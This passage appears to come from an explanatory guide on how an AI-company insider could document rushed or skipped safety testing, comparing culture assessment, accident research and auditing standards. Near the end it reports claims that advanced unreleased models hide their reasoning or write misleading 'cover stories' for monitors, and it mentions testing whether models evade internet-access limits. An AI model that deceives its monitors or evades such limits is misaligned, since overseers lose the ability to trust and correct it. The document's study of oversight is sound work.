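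Suppose 10 of 12 testers describe a check they dropped, but only 3 of 18 people in security and engineering do. The testers' account would look accurate, but the pressure would seem to fall mainly on them. If 15 of the 18 also described a check they dropped, the assessor would have much better grounds for blaming the culture of the whole company.

An accident researcher would want to see how haste could lead to harm. If one of the skipped tests checks whether a model can get around its limits on internet access, the researcher would ask what happens when a model has that fault and nobody runs the test. Suppose that monitoring after release catches 80 percent of such faults before they do harm. Monitoring would then cut the chance that at least one fault gets through from 88 percent to about 34 percent. But if the same launch schedule leaves the monitoring team short of staff, the chance could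 rise most of the way back to 88 percent. The researcher would therefore also ask for the monitoring team's records.

The two OpenAI employees whose e-mails Business Standard described could later point to an attack. The invented employee has no such incident, so the file can't establish how often skipped tests lead to harm, but it is also free of hindsight bias.

An auditor would be the easiest of the three to satisfy, because the file already has a criterion and covers every release. GAO considers original documents more reliable than copies, and testimony more reliable when the witness is unbiased and has direct knowledge. The employee has direct knowledge but may be biased by a quarrel with a manager. The auditor would therefore get the waiver forms and test logs from the company and use the employee's account to help interpret them.

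The auditor would also judge how serious the weakness is. GAO's three considerations are the size of the likely effect, its likelihood, and the nature of the weakness, including whether it involves misconduct. The invented weakness recurs at nearly every release, and there is no sign of misconduct, because the manager recorded each waiver openly. The size of the effect depends on which tests staff skipped. The weakness is minor if 50 of the 54 tests checked the wording of polite refusals, but serious if they checked whether the models would help someone make a weapon.

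| | Safety-culture assessment | Accident research | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | A team or a whole organization | A chain of decisions and failures that leads to harm | One safeguard or promise, or several that guard against the same problem |
| Accepted evidence | Surveys, interviews, observation and records that point the same way | Dated decisions, near misses, and uneventful cases for comparison | Original records that the auditor has checked against another source |
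| Threshold | No agreed score, so the assessor has to judge | No fixed probability, but evidence for every link in the chain | Enough to "persuade a knowledgeable person that the findings are reasonable" |
| Access needed | Staff at every level, in confidence | Technical staff, records of several safeguards, and similar organizations | The criterion, the original records and the people who operate the safeguard |
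| Typical error | Mistaking good morale or guarded answers for a good safety culture | Treating habits that most safe organizations share as signs of disaster | Approving a company that keeps weak promises |
| Possible conclusion without an incident | Staff in many teams put deadlines ahead of safety checks | A known route to harm is open, though nobody can say how often it will lead to an accident | The company isn't doing what it promised, and the weakness is serious or minor |
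| What the invented file lacks | A second method and other teams | A record of what the remaining safeguards would catch | Proof that the logs are complete, and a list of what each skipped test was for |

An employee with limited time should probably begin with the auditor's standard, because it requires the least from other people. The audit finding can then give a regulator a reason to pay for the interviews and technical work that the other two standards require.

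### A harder concern: "leaders do not care about safety"

A concern about leaders' attitudes is much harder to prove. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported that several employees of leading AI companies felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Neither claim is the same as saying that executives don't care. An executive can be out of touch through ignorance, and the fear about profits is a prediction that later decisions will test.

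To apply GAO's four parts, the employee of the invented company first needs a better criterion than a slogan such as "safety comes first". GAO's list of typical control deficiencies provides one. It includes managers who learn of a weakness but neither correct it nor conclude that it needs no correction. An investigator can check whether leaders did either for each problem that staff reported.

The employee can also look at how leaders choose when safety conflicts with the schedule. Suppose, again with invented figures, that over two years executives granted four of the safety team's 20 requests for delays and 12 of the legal team's 20. If executives had treated the two teams alike, a gap at least this large in the legal team's favour would arise by chance only about 1 percent of the time. Comparing the teams helps distinguish impatience with safety from impatience with all delays. But the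 safety team may have asked for longer delays or explained them badly, so an investigator should compare requests of similar length.

Even a perfect record of these decisions would not establish the executives' motive. They may have rejected 16 of the safety team's requests because they didn't care, because they thought the risks were small, or because they believed a more careless rival would get ahead if they waited. Messages can show whether they knew about the requests and what reasons they gave for rejecting them. But people sometimes write down better reasons than their real ones, so no file is likely to prove that the executives didn't care.

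A regulator usually doesn't need that proof. Whatever the executives' motive, the remedy might be to let someone with no responsibility for the launch date decide on delays. Motive matters more for predicting what executives will do next, because an indifferent executive will look for a way around the new rule, while a mistaken one may change course when shown the evidence. How executives respond to the file is therefore useful evidence of their motive.

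We can sort the real companies' replies to Mills in the same way. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had delayed pre-training (the first and largest stage of building a model) for a recent model to allow for more security. Because delay is expensive, that is evidence in its leaders' favour if records confirm the dates and the reason. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and outsiders will be able to see whether they do.

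People outside OpenAI have also described how it responded to warnings. According to Business Standard, independent security researchers found flaws that exposed employees' internal communications, and said OpenAI at first disregarded their reports. These researchers did not share the staff's disappointments, so their account adds more than another employee's would. It is about how the company handled certain reports, not what any executive felt, so dated messages could confirm or refute it.

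### What a regulator and the public can each check

Anyone can save a copy of a company's safety framework and note when it releases its models. If the company publishes a safety report with each model, an outsider can compare the tests in the report with those the framework promises. In the invented example, the public might notice that the reports list fewer results after January. But they couldn't see the waivers, the reasons for them or the unanswered objections, so they couldn't tell whether the company was rushing or just writing shorter reports.

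A regulator with legal access could read the original logs and waiver forms, interview testers without their managers present, and ask the company to run the 54 skipped tests. If the logs had disappeared, the regulator could follow GAO, which tells auditors to consider whether missing evidence is itself the basis for a finding. The employee can help by telling a lawful recipient where each record is, without copying any.

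The regulator could then publish almost everything in the table of releases. The numbers of days, waivers and objections would be of little use to a rival or a criminal, unlike the test results. The company might object that the figures are embarrassing, but that doesn't make them secret.

Neither the regulator nor the public can easily tell whether the tests are good enough. The regulator could at least check a few by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether the testers find it.

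### Whether the numbers will be gamed or miss what matters

People measure days, waivers and answered objections as proxies because they can't measure safety directly. Critics can reasonably object that companies will learn to improve the proxies without becoming safer. The invented company could have done this by planning only as many tests for each release after January as staff had time to run. The same 186 tests would then have been 100% of the plan, with no waivers.

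An auditor can prevent that trick by comparing every release with the same list of tests. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of accepting a company's, and to protect their criteria against gaming. An auditor could also rerun a few tests at random, without telling the company in advance which ones. But new tricks will appear, and a measure can lose its meaning even when nobody is cheating. For example, the count of minor findings at American nuclear plants lost its meaning when inspectors began to screen out more of them.

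The employee's file is less exposed to this problem than later ones will be. Staff filled in the forms and logs before anyone knew that somebody would count them, so the company had no reason to manipulate the numbers. Once a regulator announces that it is counting waivers, a low count will be much less reassuring, but a high count will still be worth investigating because a company that wanted to look good would have avoided it.

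The objection that proxies miss what matters is harder to answer. Mills reported that, according to people familiar with the companies' internal debates, the most advanced unreleased models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. A company could run all 40 tests without rushing, score perfectly on every measure in the employee's file, and still release a model that had deceived the testers. Another company might drop ten useless tests, spend the time on two good ones and score badly. The completion figures are good evidence about whether a company keeps its promises under pressure, but much weaker evidence about whether its models are dangerous.

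Measuring can also distort what insiders choose to report. The employee may be most worried that colleagues have stopped voicing doubts in meetings, which wouldn't appear in any log. The employee should still include this worry in the file, in a separate section labeled as a personal impression, and list a few meetings where people held back and who else was there. A regulator shouldn't give the impression much weight alone, but could ask the others who attended.
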